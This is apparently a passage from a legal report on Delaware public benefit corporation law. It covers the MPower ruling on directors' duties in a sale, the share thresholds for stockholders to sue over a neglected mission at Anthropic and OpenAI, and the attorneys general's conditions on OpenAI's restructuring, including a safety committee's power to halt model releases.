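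If the highest bidder for an AI developer planned to shut down its safety team, the board of a PBC could sell to someone else for less, or refuse to sell. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that some lawyers call the form a "sweet pill", after the poison pills that companies use to fend off takeovers, and that on one view it could even require directors to refuse such a bid. Cook's opinion supports only the view that they may refuse it. Price is still one of the three interests, and a board that weighed all three and took the higher bid would probably be safe too.

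The standard of review is less settled. In a sale of control, a court normally applies enhanced scrutiny because even honest directors may have mixed motives when their company is for sale. It examines whether the directors had a reasonable goal, whether they used reasonable means, and whether the means fitted the goal. Cook thought that directors of a PBC could have the same mixed motives. He suggested that a court might apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside "the range of reasonableness".

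Suppose MPower had received two offers, one at $3 a share from a firm that planned to stop lending to foreign students, and one at $2.25 from a firm that would continue. Under such a test, the directors could probably accept either offer reasonably. But taking $2.25 would be hard to defend if the lower bidder offered nothing extra to students, employees or anyone else.

Frederick Alexander and his co-authors proposed a different version in a 2014 article, which Cook cites. Under it, a court could check whether the directors had obtained the most total value they reasonably could, then defer to them on how to divide it between stockholders and the public. That would be easier for a judge to apply in MPower's case than in an AI company's, because nobody knows how to add the value of a safer model to a share price.

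Cook left the question open because the safe harbour decided the case. That raises a doubt about how much difference "PBC" enhanced scrutiny could make. If directors meet the safe harbour's three conditions, the law already treats them as having fulfilled their duties, so a stricter standard of review wouldn't change the result. It would matter if directors missed a condition, or if courts used it to judge whether directors were informed. Cook also left that second possibility undecided, and wrote that some might object that it would defeat the purpose of the safe harbour.

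### How the safe harbour decided the case

Cook required the plaintiffs to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed to meet at least one of the conditions. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee's members were disinterested.

Cook applied both possible tests to whether the committee was informed. Under the business judgment rule, the plaintiffs needed to show gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness, and they conceded that they couldn't. Under enhanced scrutiny, they needed to show that the committee's efforts to inform itself were unreasonable. They argued that Gordian had done a poor job and hadn't approached obvious investors such as Sallie Mae and SoFi. Cook replied that this concerned only stockholders' financial interests, one of three interests the directors had to learn about, and that the complaint contained nothing about the other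 two.

He read the third condition, about ordinary, sound judgment, as a test for waste. Under that old doctrine, a transaction is waste only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower had received cash it badly needed. Almost no real transaction is waste in this sense, so boards will rarely fail the third condition.

The aiding-and-abetting claim against Tilden Park and King Street also failed, because directors inside the safe harbour have by law committed no breach that anyone could aid. Exculpation leaves the breach in place and only excuses directors from paying damages for it, and Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2015 that it doesn't protect outsiders who helped. The PBC safe harbour therefore protects more people than exculpation does. If an investor pressed an AI developer's board into a reckless launch and the directors met the three conditions, stockholders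 could not sue the investor for abetting them.

Glover and Korn point out that the safe harbour covers only directors' decisions, and that a controlling stockholder can owe duties of its own. Cook did not consider whether the two firms had become controlling stockholders of MPower.

### What sank the plaintiffs

The plaintiffs brought the kind of complaint that stockholders bring against an ordinary company. According to Morrison Foerster, it used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what sort of company MPower was. The plaintiffs argued that no balancing had occurred, but only in a later brief, where a plaintiff can't add new facts. Their sole support was the absence of any record of balancing. Cook called the argument conclusory and thought it tried to shift the burden of proof to the directors.

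He also pointed out twice that the plaintiffs could have learned more before suing. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, but these plaintiffs never asked to. The minutes might have shown whether the committee discussed students, and how much.

As a result, the case provides very little evidence about whether MPower's directors took its mission seriously. The law firm Cooley attributes MPower's win to omissions in the complaint rather than to any proof in the record that the committee had balanced the interests. The committee was about to give two investment firms control of a student lender, but the opinion contains no sign that anyone in the lawsuit asked the obvious question of whether the new owners would keep lending to international students. The plaintiffs wanted a better price, and the directors relied on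 the PBC statute in their defense.

### How far can boards rely on the ruling?

The law firms that have written about the case mostly advise companies and boards. They broadly agree that it is good for directors, but they also warn directors not to relax. Wachtell Lipton, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, writes that choosing the form is "not a free pass". Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) attributes much of the result to the committee's independence, its separate advisers and its search for other offers. Nearly all of the firms tell boards to keep minutes that cover all three interests. That is sensible advice, but Cook didn't require it. Glover and Korn note that he did not hold that a board would lose its protection if its minutes didn't mention those interests.

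Morrison Foerster sees a troubling implication in Cook's statement that plaintiffs must allege that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Taken literally, this could mean that a director escapes liability by having studied any one of them. A board that commissioned a thorough revenue forecast and ignored the public would then count as informed. A later judge is unlikely to accept this reading, because it would leave section 365(a) with almost no content. The complaint before Cook covered only one of the three interests, so he had no reason to decide what happens when a plaintiff covers two.

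The firms also disagree about how firmly he settled the *Revlon* question. Glover and Korn treat his answer as a holding. Morrison Foerster says that he did not rely on it and that it doesn't bind future courts. Morrison Foerster has a point, because the safe harbour was enough to end the case, but section 365(a) is so clear that another judge would struggle to reach a different answer.

Cook's decision is a trial court's, and Delaware's Supreme Court could disagree. Sidley mentions no appeal in its September 2026 account, and there appears to have been no news of one since. There also seems to have been no later ruling on PBC directors' duties. Simmerman and colleagues write that there was no direct case law before the decision. Greco and Guarnera, slightly more carefully, call it the first written decision on PBC directors' duties in a change of control, which leaves room for earlier rulings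 from the bench.

In court, PBCs and ordinary companies may also differ less than the *Revlon* holding suggests. In 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporation law, which protects certain transactions if disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the case under section 144 too. Greco and Guarnera infer that the section may now also protect sales of control at ordinary companies. If so, directors of those companies would still have to seek the best price, but stockholders would find it harder to hold them liable for failing to do so.

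### What would a better complaint need?

A stockholder with a stronger case would start by requesting company records. Since March 2025, section 220 has mostly limited stockholders to formal documents, such as minutes and the materials directors received for their meetings. Informal emails are not included, according to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). If required documents such as minutes don't exist, a court may order the company to produce others, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In one case under the new rules, published on the Delaware Courts website, a judge awarded a stockholder the "functional equivalents" of missing records after the company failed to take part in good faith.

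The complaint would then have to address all three interests. Against MPower, it might have alleged that the committee met six times, discussed dilution and the cash deadline at each meeting, and never asked what the new owners planned for student lending or the staff. A judge would have to assume these factual allegations were true.

With facts like these, the plaintiffs could argue that the directors were not informed and so fell outside the safe harbour. But because of the exculpation clause in MPower's charter, they would still have to prove bad faith to win damages from directors with no personal stake. Cook thought it "conceivable" that a plaintiff could do so by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. That phrase, from a 2009 Supreme Court case about directors selling an ordinary company, does not cover a board that tried and did badly.

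Section 365(c) removes most of this opening. When directors have no conflict of interest, even an utter failure to balance does not count as bad faith for exculpation purposes. MPower's directors hadn't raised section 365(c), so Cook discussed it only in a footnote and made no ruling on it.

As the footnote points out, the statute doesn't specify whose conflict counts. If only conflicts among the people who made the decision count, MPower's committee was safe, because the plaintiffs had conceded that its members were disinterested. If conflicts anywhere on the board count, one conflicted director who took no part in the decision might expose the others. Even then, the plaintiffs would have had to show more than that Tilden Park chose two of the directors, since being a nominee is not in itself a conflict. They could have tried to show that those directors worked for Tilden Park or had money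 in it.

A plaintiff who can't point to a conflict has two other options. The plaintiff can rely on a charter that reverses the default in section 365(c), if the company has one, or ask for an injunction instead of damages, since exculpation doesn't prevent injunctions. The MPower plaintiffs initially asked for an injunction but dropped the request at the final hearing.

Stockholders like these are also odd people to rely on to defend a mission. They sued because they were about to lose most of their stake. To do better, they would have had to investigate whether the committee had neglected students, hoping to get more money for themselves.

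### Releasing a model over the safety team's objection

Suppose the safety staff of an AI developer warn management in writing that a new model gives too much help to people who want to attack power grids. They want two months to retrain it, but the chief executive wants to launch next week. Nobody is selling control of the company, so a court would have no obvious reason to apply enhanced scrutiny. If a stockholder later sued, the court would most likely ask whether the directors had been grossly negligent in informing themselves.

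In the first hypothetical case, the board does its work. The directors receive the staff's memo and question the head of safety for an hour. They ask what a delay would cost, what a blackout would do to the people affected, and whether the companies that defend power grids need the model too. Then they vote seven to two to launch, and the minutes record the discussion.

The safe harbour almost certainly covers the directors. They had the important information, the shares they own don't count as a conflict, and the launch brings in revenue, so it isn't waste. A judge would not ask whether the launch was good for humanity, even if someone later used the model to black out a city. The staff's objection helps the directors in court because it shows they heard the case against launching. The safe harbour would protect them equally well if they had sided with the staff and given up two months of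 sales.

If the directors approve the launch on a ten-minute call without ever receiving the memo, and the company keeps no record of any discussion, the missing record alone would not be enough to hold them liable. The MPower plaintiffs relied on the same kind of absence and lost, but they had never asked for the records. A stockholder who asks and learns that the company has nothing about safety can say so in a complaint, and can add that the directors failed to obtain a warning their own employees had already written.

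Such a complaint might well survive a motion to dismiss. The directors would reply that they relied on the chief executive, who told them testing had gone well. Delaware law generally lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Launching a powerful model without asking about safety looks reckless at a company whose mission is to benefit humanity, but a judge could see it as ordinary carelessness.

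Even if the stockholder won, the directors would probably pay nothing, because of exculpation. The court might order the company to suspend the model. The directors could then hold a proper meeting, read the memo and approve the launch again, this time with the safe harbour's protection.

A conflict of interest would put the directors at greater risk than a missing record. If one director also owned a data-centre business that would earn $300 million from the launch, that director wouldn't be disinterested and couldn't use the safe harbour. Section 365(c) would no longer prevent a court from treating the failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith, so damages would become possible. The other directors might also face damages, depending on how a court answers the question in Cook's footnote.

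The law firm Akerman advises boards to document their consideration of all three interests, and an AI developer's lawyers will presumably make sure that the minutes mention the benefit to humanity. Glover and Korn caution that the quality of the discussion will matter more than a formal reference to each interest, but a judge who sees only the minutes may find it hard to tell whether the board discussed an interest seriously or only mentioned it.

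Because of the rules about records, it also matters where safety staff put an objection. Directors can't easily claim they didn't know about a memo in the board's papers, and a stockholder may be able to obtain it later. If the same warning is only in an email to a manager, the directors may never read it, and a stockholder will usually have no right to see it.

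## Who can sue when directors neglect the mission?

Section 367 of the Delaware Code lets stockholders sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they own at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, owning $2 million of stock is also enough, which is a lower threshold at any company worth more than $100 million. Stockholders can combine their holdings to qualify, and they must meet the threshold on the day they file.

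Delaware sets no such minimum stake for ordinary derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the corporation's behalf. The owner of a single share can sue a PBC's directors for selling themselves company property at half price, but not for neglecting the company's public benefit. The stockholders who sued over MPower's rescue met the minimum because they held nearly 30% of its common stock.

### How the rule tightened in 2020

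An earlier version of the section, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided that stockholders with the same holdings "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" over the balancing requirement. It didn't mention individual suits, in which stockholders sue over an injury to themselves rather than to the corporation. A small stockholder could have argued that an individual suit needed no minimum holding, and a company could have replied that the section allowed only derivative suits. The current text resolves that dispute by forbidding "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" unless the plaintiffs own enough stock.

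The synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) describes this change as a clarification, so legislators may have thought that small stockholders never had the right to sue. The same bill also favoured directors by providing that, unless the charter says otherwise, their failure to balance competing interests is not bad faith.

The new wording probably also closed a way around the minimum, the double derivative suit, in which a stockholder of a parent company sues over a wrong at a subsidiary the parent controls. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo thought a parent's stockholders might be able to enforce a subsidiary PBC's mission this way, though with great difficulty. Those stockholders own no shares in the subsidiary, so the present text seems to exclude them. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has no stockholders, so the question doesn't arise there.

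### What it would take at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was valued at $965 billion before it went public, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A 2% stake was worth about $19.3 billion, so only very large investors could have sued over the mission.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading opened at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Reaching the $2 million needed to sue took about 24,100 shares at the offering price and about 17,940 at the opening price. Listing the shares made it nearly 10,000 times cheaper to qualify, but $2 million is still a lot of money for most people. At the offering price, an employee with 500 shares would need 48 colleagues with 500 each to join the suit.

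The number of shares needed to sue goes up when the price goes down. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster and the shares fell from $83 to $41.50, plaintiffs would need about 48,200 of them, so it would be harder to sue when there was more reason to.

Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also have owned stock when the directors made the decision in dispute. A campaign group therefore couldn't buy shares after a reckless launch and sue over it. But it could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock today and hold it in case the directors later neglect the mission. Many charitable foundations could afford that, and they would be investing the money rather than spending it.

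OpenAI Group PBC has no listed shares, so only the 2% test applies. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the latest valuation, at which a 2% stake is worth $25 billion. An investor who had supplied the whole $11 billion would own less than 1%. The OpenAI Foundation, which held 26% when the current structure began, easily qualifies. If OpenAI listed its shares, the minimum would fall to $2 million.

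Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has the power to elect a majority of the board. Neither the statute nor Anthropic's prospectus settles whether the trust could also sue, but it probably couldn't do so alone. It holds far less than 2% of the company's shares, and its special Class T stock would be hard to value at $2 million because it carries no economic rights. A lawyer for the trust could reply that a buyer would pay far more than that to choose most of the board of a $2 trillion company, but section 367 refers to market value, and Class T stock has no market.

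The trust could still sue alongside other stockholders who own enough shares. It can also remove the directors it elects, which would usually be quicker than suing them.

### Everyone else

Users of Claude or ChatGPT, members of the public, employees with small holdings, and people harmed by an AI system have no right to sue under section 367. Most of them would have no case even without the minimum shareholding, because PBC directors owe their duties only to the corporation and its stockholders.

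People harmed by a company's conduct keep whatever rights they have under other laws. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence and might recover its losses. But it couldn't ask a court to make the directors give proper weight to hospitals in future decisions.

Delaware doesn't have a public official enforce a PBC's mission either. Not For Private Gain (2025), a May letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, said they had no direct power to stop a PBC's board from putting profit ahead of its mission unless the board committed a crime. Its signatories were campaigning for tougher conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, so they had a reason to stress the gap. But one of them was Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book about PBCs, and section 367 supports their claim because it contains no exception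 for the state.

An attorney general has some indirect power over a PBC that no charity controls, such as Anthropic. Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law lets the state's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for abusing its corporate powers. Judges reserve that remedy for serious wrongdoing, and they seem very unlikely to dissolve a $2 trillion company because its directors did a bad job of balancing the three interests that PBC law requires them to balance. Attorneys general can also use consumer-protection law against any company that lies to its customers about safety testing, whether or not it is a PBC.

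A state could also sue as an investor, through a public pension fund. If the fund owned $2 million of Anthropic's stock, it would have the same right to sue over the mission as any other stockholder.

### What would a winning plaintiff get?

A successful plaintiff would usually not receive money. Exculpation shields directors from damages if they had no conflict of interest, and any damages in a derivative suit go to the corporation rather than to the public. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo conclude that, without a conflict, a plaintiff would have to seek an injunction. An injunction might only delay a model's release, since the board could reconsider the release properly and approve it again.

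A court would also have to issue the order early, but stockholders usually learn of a release when the company announces it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) by then, anyone can copy them, and no court can get them back.

Derivative plaintiffs must also first ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that asking would be futile because too many of the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. In 2021, in a case about Facebook, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors don't lose their impartiality merely because they face a claim for which exculpation protects them from damages. Exculpation normally covers a failure to balance, so the board accused of neglecting the mission would often decide whether the suit went ahead, even if the plaintiff wanted only an injunction.

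### Why stockholders seldom sue for the public

The 2025 letter "Not For Private Gain" said that no reported case had enforced a PBC's mission in the decade since Delaware adopted the form. The MPower case is hardly an exception, since its plaintiffs wanted a better price for their shares.

Investors who think the board cares too much about the mission can also use Section 367, because stockholders' financial interests are one of the three things directors must balance. One of Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's examples of a possible complaint is that the directors have stopped pursuing a return for stockholders. An investor could make that claim against an AI developer that kept a profitable model off the market for safety reasons.

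Suing on the public's behalf makes little financial sense for a shareholder. In a hypothetical case, an investor owns $2 million of stock in a $2 trillion company, or one millionth of it. The investor spends $3 million on lawyers to delay an unsafe model, and the delay prevents an accident that would have cost the company $100 billion. The investor's share of that saving is $100,000. Nearly all the benefit goes to the people who would have been hurt, who pay nothing towards the lawsuit.

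In other stockholder suits, lawyers often work for a share of the money they recover, but a suit over a neglected mission would usually recover none. Delaware courts can also award fees when a suit helps the company in some other way. If the suit had stopped a product launch, the lawyer would have to persuade the judge that this helped the company despite the lost sales.

Investors who own a little of everything have a better reason to sue. If a pension fund has $500 billion spread across the economy, and a cyberattack using an AI model takes 1% off the value of its holdings, it loses $5 billion. The stockholder in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* wanted Meta's directors to consider this kind of loss. The court held that directors of an ordinary company don't have to, but a PBC's directors must take account of the people and businesses their company affects. A fund that sued an AI developer's board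 to protect the rest of its portfolio would also protect the public. However, large funds rarely sue over a company's strategy and generally prefer to vote or talk to management.

### Reports and records

Stockholders who don't sue depend mostly on information from the company. Section 366 requires the company to send them a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives for the mission and for the people the company affects, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company did.

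Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, it can choose ones that are easy to meet. An AI developer could adopt "wide access to AI" as an objective and measure it by the number of users. It would then report its commercial growth as progress for humanity and seem to comply with the section.

The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use an outside standard, although its charter or bylaws can require both. An unpublished statement wouldn't stay private for long at a listed company, because any of its many stockholders could give it to a journalist, but it might at OpenAI, which isn't listed.

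A stockholder who sued to obtain an overdue statement would be enforcing section 366, not the balancing requirement, so the ownership minimum in section 367 presumably wouldn't apply. One share might be enough to sue.

The right to inspect records under section 220 doesn't depend on a minimum holding, but a stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show some credible basis for suspecting it. The March 2025 amendments mostly limited inspection to formal documents. They also require stockholders to describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity", and let the company place reasonable restrictions on how stockholders use what they find. Someone with ten shares in Anthropic might learn from the minutes that the directors never discussed a model's dangers, yet be unable to publish that or sue over it.

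### Suing over what the company told investors

Investors can also sue under federal securities law, however few shares they own. A company must not mislead people who buy its shares, and buyers can sue if a false statement costs them money. Suppose an AI developer told investors that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities but had skipped the tests on its latest one. If the shares fell when this became public, people who had relied on the market price when they bought could have a strong claim.

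They would have much more trouble suing over the mission itself, because courts generally treat vague or aspirational statements as ones no reasonable investor relies on. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard for promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it, and a promise to benefit humanity is vaguer than most codes of ethics.

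Warnings also protect a company from these suits, because an investor who has read about a risk can hardly claim later to be surprised by it. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of warnings, including one that voting stockholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This focus on investors reflects the purpose of securities law, which requires a company to be honest with them about its mission. A company could comply by admitting that it would put revenue first, and any damages would go to people who had bought shares.

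### The model law's alternative

Many other states require more of benefit corporations than Delaware does. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) lists requirements such as third-party evaluation, public annual reports, and a director or officer with special responsibility for the public benefit.

The model law on which many of these states based their statutes also creates a "benefit enforcement proceeding", the only way to sue a benefit corporation or its directors for failing to pursue a public benefit. The company, any director, or stockholders who own at least 2% of any class of its shares or 5% of a parent company can bring one. The charter or bylaws can give other people the same right. The company itself owes no damages for failing to produce a public benefit, so the main purpose of a proceeding is to get a court order.

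The model law would make it harder for investors in a company of Anthropic's size to sue, and easier for insiders. It has no $2 million alternative, so holders of Anthropic's listed stock would need a stake worth billions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could sue because it owns the Class T stock, and so could a director who had voted against releasing a model and lost.

The right to add other plaintiffs may be the most useful part for an AI developer. Its charter could name a university or a consumer group, which could then sue over the mission without owning shares.

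A Delaware PBC probably can't copy this for the balancing requirement, because section 367 excludes any plaintiff without enough stock. It could try writing a separate duty into its charter and specifying who may enforce it. Not For Private Gain proposed something like this for OpenAI. It called for a charter that puts the mission ahead of investors' interests and suggested, as one option, that the charter include an enforcement system at least as independent and strong as oversight by the attorneys general.

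OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A stockholder with less than 2% of the stock who sued to enforce that rule could argue that section 367 doesn't apply, because the rule replaces balancing on those issues. No court appears to have considered the argument.

### Is there a good reason to keep most people out?

Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo say the minimum holding is meant to reserve these suits for stockholders with an appreciable stake. The worry is that without it, lawyers could sue after every product launch and settle for a fee, or a competitor could buy a few shares and sue to delay a rival's model. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI business, has already sued OpenAI over its mission, though on other legal grounds.

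Letting beneficiaries sue is especially hard when the mission is to benefit humanity, because everyone is an intended beneficiary. Some patients could sue because a medical model was released too late, and others because it was released at all. If directors had to defend against all these lawsuits, few companies would choose to become PBCs.

These are good reasons not to let everybody sue, but weaker reasons for Delaware's particular rule. The safe harbour already lets a judge dismiss most poor cases early, and exculpation removes most of the money that might attract opportunists. The minimum stake also does not screen plaintiffs by motive. At Anthropic, a competitor can easily find $2 million, but an engineer who saw the company skip a safety test may not be able to. At OpenAI, a $25 billion minimum keeps out almost everyone.

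The shortage of cases doesn't show whether the rule works. The rule may have prevented many bad lawsuits, or it may be that few people would have paid for a suit that offers so little, even without the rule.

Charity law deals with the same difficulty by letting an attorney general act on behalf of the people a charity is meant to help, who generally can't sue its directors themselves. This keeps out competitors and fee-seeking lawyers without leaving enforcement to investors. OpenAI is subject to this kind of public oversight, but Anthropic isn't.

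## What did the attorneys general require when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation?

Because a charity controlled OpenAI, Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California had a say in how it became a PBC. They obtained about 20 concessions, which Bonta's office recorded in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit and Jennings's office recorded in a Statement of No Objection. The two documents, known together as the restructuring agreements, largely overlap. Most of the differences between OpenAI Group PBC and an ordinary PBC come from these agreements.

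### From nonprofit to PBC

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, the form Delaware nonprofits use, according to the certificate attached to its California charity registration (OpenAI, 2017).

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly, which is a stronger form of control than choosing its board. It also kept the right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

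In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end this arrangement. A new PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. As the Not For Private Gain coalition points out, the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation.

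Opponents of the plan appealed to the two states. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, argued that giving up control would itself violate the duty the nonprofit's directors owed its beneficiaries. In *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, another group asked Bonta to investigate and sue.

OpenAI changed course in May. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) said its board had decided, after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general, that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder in the PBC. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two states. In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain objected that a controlling shareholder would still have much less power than the nonprofit had as the subsidiary's manager.

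The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025, one day after the date on California's memorandum. OpenAI also reached a new agreement with Microsoft, its largest outside investor. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and that OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### Why the two states could set terms

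A charity's assets must keep serving its purpose. If a charity that runs a free clinic wants to sell the building to a hotel chain at half price, the attorney general can sue to stop it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under California law, the state's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, including those from other states.

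The nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of OpenAI's business. The attorneys general could object that the nonprofit was getting too little for what it gave up, or that no price was high enough because control was how it pursued its mission. Jennings began her review in October 2024, when news of a conversion first emerged, and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to study the finances. Bonta's promise not to object depended on the deal being fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view".

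Some campaigners wanted the states to block OpenAI's restructuring. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* opposed a version of the plan that would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The attorneys general negotiated instead. They could have lost a lawsuit, and OpenAI presumably didn't want to spend years raising money while one was pending.

### Control of the board

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares, which nobody else holds. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the board can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create any other stock with voting rights in director elections.

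Other stockholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows this by a two-thirds vote, for no more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's original 26% stake left 74% in other hands, so removing a director the Foundation supported would have required the votes of about nine in ten of the other shares. Such a vote becomes easier to win if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but the threat of removal may make directors more reluctant to displease investors.

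The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, which would probably include giving up the stock. The memorandum doesn't give Bonta a veto, so if he objected he would have to go to court within those 21 days or try to undo the change afterwards.

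These rights will matter more if OpenAI lists its shares. It filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (AP, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after a listing.

### The Foundation's money

At the conversion, OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion and the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If the company issues no new shares, it would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion to meet that target.

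At the end of 2025, the Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to *The New York Times*, as cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

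Outsiders can't calculate whether the nonprofit got a good price because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old profit caps or the full terms of the warrant. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of OpenAI but was also entitled to all profits above the caps. That right could have been worth far more than a 26% stake if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily profitable, but it might have been worth nothing if OpenAI became only a very successful software company.

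The stake also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want rapid growth. A 10% rise in the share price adds about $14 billion to its assets, which it can spend on curing diseases. Not For Private Gain raises particular concern about the warrant, because its 15-year deadline could encourage the Foundation to favour speed when the public needs caution.

### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees the safety and security of OpenAI's "model development and deployment". It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even when the model's measured risk is below the thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would prevent a release. For example, it can stop a launch if it thinks the tests that rated the model's hacking ability as acceptable were poor.

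The committee had this authority before the conversion but risked losing it once the business had its own board. The memorandum therefore requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give California the contract and any material amendments, but neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public. Outsiders know that the committee can stop a release, but not whether it must approve every release in advance or has a say before the company starts to train a model.

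The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. The memorandum doesn't bar the committee's other members from serving on both boards.

### Directors, reports and meetings

Within a year of the conversion, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the SSC. He is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

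Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they don't work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides who meets that standard. Not For Private Gain has questioned the independence of two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, because both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

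OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware's statute requires one every two years. The company's senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides the training together with outside lawyers. It seems odd to give a company officer this role, since the training is partly meant to teach directors when to put the Foundation first.

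### The mission-only rule

Directors of an ordinary PBC balance three interests as they see fit. OpenAI Group's charter removes two of them from decisions about safety and security. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission on those issues, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else. This rule preserves part of an older, broader one. The contract that governed OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm put the mission ahead of profit in every decision.

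The board's papers for a launch might include a slide estimating that a two-month delay would cost $3 billion. At OpenAI, that slide could be evidence that the directors broke the charter, while at Anthropic it would help to show that the directors had informed themselves about stockholders' interests.

Directors can still consider money under the rule if they tie it to the mission of benefiting humanity. A director could argue that $3 billion would serve that mission by paying for safety research or keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival, and a judge would find it hard to tell whether the director meant it. The rule does exclude the argument that investors have waited long enough for a return.

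The memorandum bases the rule on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which a board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can use this exception to give some of the board's powers and duties to other people, to the extent it specifies. The mission-only rule fits the section less well because it leaves the decision with the directors and restricts their reasons for it.

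An investor who lost money from a delayed launch might argue that a charter can't cancel the balancing requirement, because under section 365(a) the board "shall" balance. OpenAI could reply that the charter may set the extent of a statutory duty. It could also cite *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in which Vice Chancellor Laster noted that a company's founders can tailor directors' duties. Jennings made the rule a condition of not objecting, so her office evidently considers it valid, but only a court can decide whether it is.

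#### What counts as safety and security?

The memorandum applies the rule to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" and doesn't define them further. The rule covers everything that SSC members do in that role, along with the company board's decisions on the same matters. It clearly covers a decision to release a model that can break into computer networks, and presumably also a decision about how to protect the model's weights from theft.

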